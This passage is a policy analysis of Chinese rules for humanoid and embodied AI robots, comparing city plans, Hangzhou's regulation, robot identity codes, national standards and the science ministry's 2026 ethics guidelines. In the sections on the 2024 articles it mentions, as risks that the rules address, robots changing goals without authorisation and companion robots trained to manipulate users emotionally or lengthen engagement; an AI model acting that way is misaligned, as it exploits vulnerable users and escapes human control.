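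The plan doesn't cite the 2024 guidelines, although both came from Shanghai and item 22 covers similar topics. The guidelines aim to prevent emotional dependence on humanoids, but item 15 of the plan promotes robots for "emotional companionship" at home without mentioning that risk. In July 2026, the month national rules on emotional AI services took effect, Shanghai also offered up to 20 million yuan for AI products such as companion robots, as 中国电子报 (2026) reported.

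Safety also received little publicity. The Shanghai Municipal Government's own summary of the plan, *Shanghai maps out plan for embodied AI* (2025), covers research, shared platforms and deployment but leaves out item 22.

### The three plans compared

| | Beijing | Shenzhen | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety provisions** | Common testing standards; the draft also proposed safety ratings and value alignment for homes and elder care | None among the seven tasks named in CCTV's report | Item 22 on risk assessment and human values; brief mentions elsewhere |
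| **Binding force on companies** | None | None | None |
| **Funding** | 100 billion yuan fund, shared with other industries | 10 billion yuan fund for AI and robotics; 4.5 billion yuan in incentives | Up to 50 million yuan per research project; no sum for item 22 |
| **Large models** | To be developed as the robot's "brain" | General and specialised models for robots | To be developed for planning, speech and movement |

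All three cities count large models, including LLMs, as part of the robot industry. National AI rules tend to separate a robot's conversation from its movements, but officials who fund robots treat the model and the body as one product. Shanghai's item 22 could in principle lead to a single risk assessment covering both.

### Should promotion come first?

Officials who favour promotion argue that the industry is still young. Beijing's humanoid industry was worth less than 10 billion yuan in 2025, according to 北京日报's *向前再“跨”一步，北京机器人产业有望开启新一轮增长空间* (2026). Liang Hongjun, an official in the city's economy and information technology bureau, told the newspaper that companies across China opened many humanoid training sites in early 2026, but that thinking about how to build them had clearly changed by the second half of the year. A detailed rule written in January might therefore have been out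 of date by autumn.

Ding Ning, of Shenzhen's institute for AI and robotics, told 经济参考报 that robots need access to real settings and data to learn how the physical world works. If so, keeping robots in laboratories until they are safe might deny them the experience they need to become safe. Yu, the Longgang party secretary, says new technology also needs dedicated offices and stable policies to offset the uncertainty companies face.

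Competition pushes in the same direction. *具身智能发展趋势与展望* (郑南宁, 杨勐 and colleagues, 2025) offers its policy advice as a way to help China lead a global race in embodied AI. Chinese cities also compete with one another. Beijing and Shanghai have both courted robot companies based in Shenzhen's Nanshan district, according to China Policy, so a city that introduced strict rules alone might worry about losing companies. But Xu Kun, an investment banker quoted in the same report, says many companies open branches in several cities because Beijing is strong in algorithms, the Yangtze delta in manufacturing and the Pearl River delta in parts. One city's safety rule would probably not outweigh those advantages, and a national rule would remove the problem.

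One argument against waiting is that people are exposed to risk in the meantime. 李智 and 陈盈盈, for example, call for checks before a robot reaches the market because of the risk to people's privacy. An opinion piece on Shenzhen Government Online makes a commercial argument, describing trust as "strategic infrastructure" for AI that works in the physical world. On this view, early safety rules help the industry, because a widely reported injury could put off buyers of every brand.

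MIIT's 2023 guiding opinions call for planning development and safety together rather than choosing between them. That is reasonable, but Shanghai's plan specifies funding for most of its development measures and none for safety.

The argument for waiting is strongest for detailed technical limits, such as a maximum walking speed, which engineers may not yet know how to set. It is much weaker for accident reports, which would cost companies little and give regulators the evidence they need to set such limits later. Neither Beijing's draft nor Shanghai's plan calls for such reports. Shanghai could start without a new law by requiring a risk assessment and a promise to report injuries from any company that takes its 10 million yuan subsidy for putting robots to use.

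## City law, robot identity codes and national rules, December 2025 to December 2026

Hangzhou went further than the three larger cities by passing a law. On 29 December 2025, the standing committee of its people's congress adopted regulations to promote the embodied intelligent robot industry, according to *China's first local law to boost embodied AI robotics passed in Hangzhou*. The regulations needed the provincial legislature's approval and took effect on 1 May 2026. Local regulations bind companies, unlike Shanghai's 2024 guidelines.

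Hangzhou's companies hold over 80 percent of China's market for four-legged robots and more than half of the market for humanoids. *China's first embodied AI robotics regulation takes effect in Hangzhou* (2026) puts the output of the city's embodied AI cluster at 106.8 billion yuan (about $15.7 billion) in 2025. Lawmakers finished the regulation in less than a year and revised clauses after visiting companies such as Unitree Robotics, Hangzhou's best-known robot maker.

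### What Hangzhou's regulation requires

These details come from the 2025 draft, *杭州市促进具身智能机器人产业发展条例（草案）*, so the adopted wording may differ. The final regulation has at least one addition, a system of codes for tracing robots.

Hangzhou's draft regulation defines an embodied intelligent robot as an intelligent agent with a physical body that interacts with its real surroundings in real time. It must combine perception, cognition, decision-making and action, and be able to complete complex tasks, whether specific or general. Shape doesn't matter, so Unitree's robot dogs qualify along with its humanoids. A welding arm that repeats one programmed movement probably doesn't qualify, because it makes no decisions. *《杭州市促进具身智能机器人产业发展条例（草案）》起草说明*, the draft's explanatory note, says the drafters wrote their own definition because China had no agreed one in law or academic work.

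A second definition covers the industry and includes companies that develop models and software for robots, so a company that supplies only the LLM for a robot's planning would seem to be covered. The draft supports research on the "brain", the "cerebellum" and the body in separate articles, but its safety duties apply to all three.

Four of the draft's 48 articles make up the safety chapter.

| Who | What the draft requires or allows |
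|---|---|
| Anyone who develops, makes, uses or provides services with the robots | Follow national law and mandatory technical standards; keep the robot within safety limits and human values; protect data |
| Anyone who passes on personal data they lawfully collected | Remove identifying details first, unless another law provides otherwise |
| Anyone responsible for data that leaks or may leak | Act immediately, notify those affected as the rules require, and report to the authorities |
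| Builders and operators of robot infrastructure | Take primary responsibility for its safety |
| City government and its departments | Strengthen supervision; explore different rules for different levels of intelligence and uses; explore a regulatory sandbox |

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out a product under official supervision before all the usual rules apply. Officials may also grant an "observation period", during which they respond first with reminders, warnings and meetings rather than punishment, but only if public safety, data security and consumers' rights are protected. For example, a maker might get a reminder for leaving a page out of its manual, but should not get one for a robot that sent video of a family's bedroom to strangers. The draft sets no maximum length for the period.

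The draft also has no penalty chapter. A company that sells a dangerous robot can still face fines under national product law, but the draft adds none. Most of the duties in the first row of the table already exist in national law or are too general for an inspector to test. The explanatory note describes this approach as "promote more, restrain less" (重促进、少束缚).

Some provisions outside the draft's safety chapter may do more for safety in practice than the chapter itself. The city would support a testing platform that offers standardised inspections, and explore having other cities in the region accept the results. The draft also encourages insurers to develop policies that cover a robot from research to use, but it doesn't require makers to have their robots tested or insured. The chapter on applications encourages companies to offer companion robots for children with special needs, but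 adds no extra safeguards for these children.

*China's first local law to boost embodied AI robotics passed in Hangzhou* mentions graded supervision and public security safeguards in the adopted version of the law. It is unclear whether lawmakers also added penalties or whether the new robot identity codes are compulsory.

### Plans in Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen

The explanatory note names Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen as models for Hangzhou because of their laws on AI, low-altitude aircraft and connected cars. It doesn't mention Shanghai's humanoid guidelines.

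None of the 59 projects in the Shanghai government's 2026 legislative plan concerns robots or AI (上海市人民政府办公厅, *上海市人民政府2026年度立法工作计划*, 2026). The plan covers only the government's own rules and the bills it intends to draft, so a proposal could still come from elsewhere. Shanghai's 2022 AI regulation remains the city's most relevant binding text.

Beijing's industrial plan to 2030, *北京市“十五五”时期现代化产业体系发展规划*, aims for 100 robots per 10,000 people and for embodied robots to grow from a "future industry" into an emerging one. It calls for basic standards on AI safety, governance and ethics but does not propose a robot law.

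Shenzhen's people's congress approved a five-year plan, *深圳市国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, in February 2026. The plan treats embodied robots as a new pillar industry and promises a test ground and open training data. It also promises rules on market access and supervision for new products, but that passage is about future industries such as brain-computer interfaces and doesn't mention robots. It is unclear whether Shenzhen intends to write a robot law.

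### A 29-character identity code

A lifecycle platform for humanoid robots opened in Beijing's E-Town in June 2026. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, it covers a humanoid's development, manufacture, market approval, sale, maintenance, retirement and recycling. A technical committee under MIIT led the work. Article 25 of the Shanghai guidelines had called for much the same oversight two years earlier, but no source shows that it led to the platform.

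Each humanoid gets a unique identity and will in future have a 29-character "ID number". The right-hand column below gives an invented example, which assumes that codes may mix letters and digits.

| Characters | What they identify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Country | CN |
| 3–6 | Maker | 7K2M |
| 7–12 | Model | HR0305 |
| 13–29 | Individual robot | 20260814B00004271 |

Suppose this robot works in a nursing home. One of its knees locks, and it falls. A technician enters the full code, CN7K2MHR030520260814B00004271, and reports the fault. The maker finds that the knee motor came from a faulty batch.

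All 6,000 robots of that model share the first 12 characters. The maker checks its production records and finds that it fitted the faulty motors to 450 robots in mid-August. The code doesn't list parts, so this check works only if the maker recorded which motor went into which robot.

The maker then looks up the 450 serial numbers on the platform. Sales records should show who bought each robot, and maintenance records show that 30 have already had both knees replaced. Another 12 have been sent for scrap, so the maker warns the recycler not to resell their legs as spare parts. It asks the owners of the remaining 408 robots to stop using them and records each repair under the robot's code. Without such records, the maker might have to recall all 6,000 robots or rely on owners seeing a notice.

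The code would help much less if an LLM update had caused the fall. A robot keeps its serial number when its software changes, so the number can't show which version was running in the corridor. The model may have a filing number with the internet regulator under the national rules for LLMs, but the 29-character code has no field for it. The platform could store the software version and the filing number alongside the code, although the Beijing government's description mentions neither.

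### Is registration compulsory?

The China Electronics Standardization Institute and the Chinese Institute of Electronics organised the drafting of a new specification on lifecycle management, which the Beijing government says "mandates" identity codes for all humanoids. But the specification binds makers only if a law or a mandatory standard backs it, and the government's description mentions no such law, deadline or penalty.

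Registration therefore looks voluntary for now, though a buyer could require a code in a contract and a city could make one a condition for subsidies. Hangzhou could become the exception if the final regulation requires codes. It is unclear whether the two systems will use the same format. Beijing's system covers only humanoids, which would leave out four-legged robots, a market that Hangzhou's companies dominate.

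### A hundred standards and ten thousand robots

China had not yet issued national coding rules for humanoid robots in August 2026, when MIIT published a draft plan for a national system of humanoid standards. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the plan would standardise unique identifiers, coding rules and ways of reading them. The ministry aims to formulate at least 100 key standards by 2028 and have more than 200 companies promote and apply them.

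The draft defines humanoids as AI-driven "intelligent terminals" that have human-like forms and abilities and can carry out complex tasks on their own. The Shanghai guidelines had not defined the term. The proposed standards cover testing, key technologies, platforms, applications and safety governance, and include ethical requirements and assessments of a robot's effects on society. In March, after a committee under MIIT released its own standards system, an interviewee had told China Daily that safety standards were the most pressing need.

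A standard system is a list of standards to write, so adopting it would not create a speed limit or a test for falls. Working groups would still have to draft each standard, and the authorities would have to decide which ones to make mandatory. Public comment closed on 23 September 2026. It is unclear whether MIIT has adopted a final version.

Work on international guidelines for embodied AI in factories began on 17 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government, the planned *Global Guidelines on Industrial Embodied Intelligence* will cover functional safety, meaning whether a machine's protective systems work when something goes wrong.

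Robots are supposed to be at work well before most of these standards exist. In June 2026, MIIT and the commission that oversees state-owned companies launched a nationwide programme to move humanoids from demonstrations into regular use. It covers manufacturing, healthcare and disaster relief (Tian, 2026, *China fast tracks humanoid robots and embodied AI into industry*). Local governments and state-owned companies had until the end of June to submit plans and until the end of November to report progress. Key products are to have entered "work mode" in a number of typical settings by the end of December.

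The programme also aims for more than 100 high-value applications. Tian describes a target of 10,000 deployed robots, but Xinhua describes a target of having the capacity to deploy about that many, which companies could meet with far fewer robots at work. Shao Hao, who heads a robotics lab at the phone maker Vivo, told Tian that a concentrated effort could help the industry settle on workable technology faster.

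The programme could also help the people writing standards. Xinhua notes that reflections and dust in a factory can interfere with a robot's sensors and that continuous operation wears out its parts. Engineers need real workplaces to measure how often these problems occur. But the benefit depends on companies recording and sharing their failures. Neither report mentions a requirement to include accidents in the November progress reports, and the deadlines give officials a reason to emphasise successes.

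### The science ministry's ethics guidelines

On 30 November 2026, China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) published ethics guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots (*智能机器人研发伦理指引*). The AI subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee wrote them. The guidelines cover intelligent robots in general, not just humanoids, and define embodied intelligence and human-robot interaction.

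The new guidelines are for the "reference" of research institutions and researchers, as 谷业凯 (2026) reported in People's Daily's *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引*, so a laboratory does not break any rule merely by ignoring them. The ministry used the same wording when it issued the subcommittee's guidelines on brain-computer interfaces, *脑机接口研究伦理指引* (2024).

The guidelines could still matter through ethics committees. The national ethics review measures of April 2026 focus on human well-being, fairness, controllability and trustworthiness, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). A committee judging whether a robot is "controllable" might well use MOST's more detailed text as a checklist.

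Gong Ke, a member of the subcommittee, gave the clearest official argument for treating robots differently from software. Gong told Science and Technology Daily that a software system may be able to undo an algorithm's mistake, but a robot may turn the same mistake into a physical act that nobody can reverse (刘垠, 2026, *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*). The argument holds when a robot drops a patient, though software can also do permanent harm, for example by sending a payment to a thief.

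Under the guidelines, developers should scale their risk assessments to the potential harm. They should repeat the assessment after a major technical update, an added function, an increase in autonomy or a move to a new setting, and go back to the ethics committee if necessary. Replacing a robot's LLM would probably count as a major update. Moving the robot from a warehouse to a nursing home would call for a new assessment even if its software stayed the same. These reassessments cover changes that a fixed identity code does not record. However, the guidelines cover research and development, and it is unclear whether they apply to updates for robots already in people's homes.

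### Comparison with the 2024 articles

Article 7 of the Shanghai guidelines calls for AI models that people can understand. MOST's transparency provisions mainly concern whether people can tell that a robot is a robot. It should carry an easily recognisable mark saying so, and must not hide this or imitate a person so closely that people mistake it for one, as 温竞华 (2026) reported in Xinhua's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*. Compliance with these provisions is much easier to check than compliance with Article 7, since an inspector only has to look at the robot. But a nurse can't learn from the mark why a robot let go of a patient. Li Tao, of Nankai University, told 刘垠 that human supervision means a real ability to understand, judge and intervene. That would also require some explanation of the model's decisions.

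The two texts differ most on autonomy. Article 19 forbids a humanoid to change its goal or method without authorisation. MOST accepts that some robots will keep learning and adapt their behaviour, and asks developers to keep them within limits that people can supervise. Developers should specify which decisions the robot may make alone and when a person must confirm. A household robot could then look for a cup on another shelf without asking, but would need approval before reaching for something in a child's hand. This approach suits an LLM planner far better than Article 19 does, although developers must choose the confirmation points themselves.

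MOST's guidelines on stopping a robot are also broader than Article 22 because they drop both of its conditions, a breach of law or ethics and a user who has lost control. They call for a way to hand control to a person, who can pause, adjust or terminate the robot's operation whenever necessary. In the earlier example, a person could stop the robot from reaching over the child without first showing that tidying toys was unethical. Being able to adjust the operation also means a person could make a two-legged robot step back and kneel instead of cutting its power. As far as Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) and the Chinese reports show, however, MOST sets no response time and doesn't require a stop button or a safe posture.

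Article 27 relies on public education to address emotional dependence, while MOST makes developers responsible. Developers of robots for children, elderly people or people with disabilities should carry out a special risk assessment and design protections against over-reliance, emotional manipulation and improper inducement. For robots that offer emotional interaction or long-term company, developers should assess how attached users may become and how hard it may be to leave, and provide a way to end the relationship. They must not optimise a robot to make people use it longer or grow more attached to it. An ethics committee could check this by asking what the developer rewarded during training, and a companion robot trained to lengthen conversations would clearly fail.

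These similarities don't show that Shanghai influenced the ministry. None of the reports on MOST's guidelines mentions the 2024 text, and worries about control and emotional dependence were already common in Chinese AI policy. National rules on AI companions, for example, had addressed dependence four months earlier.
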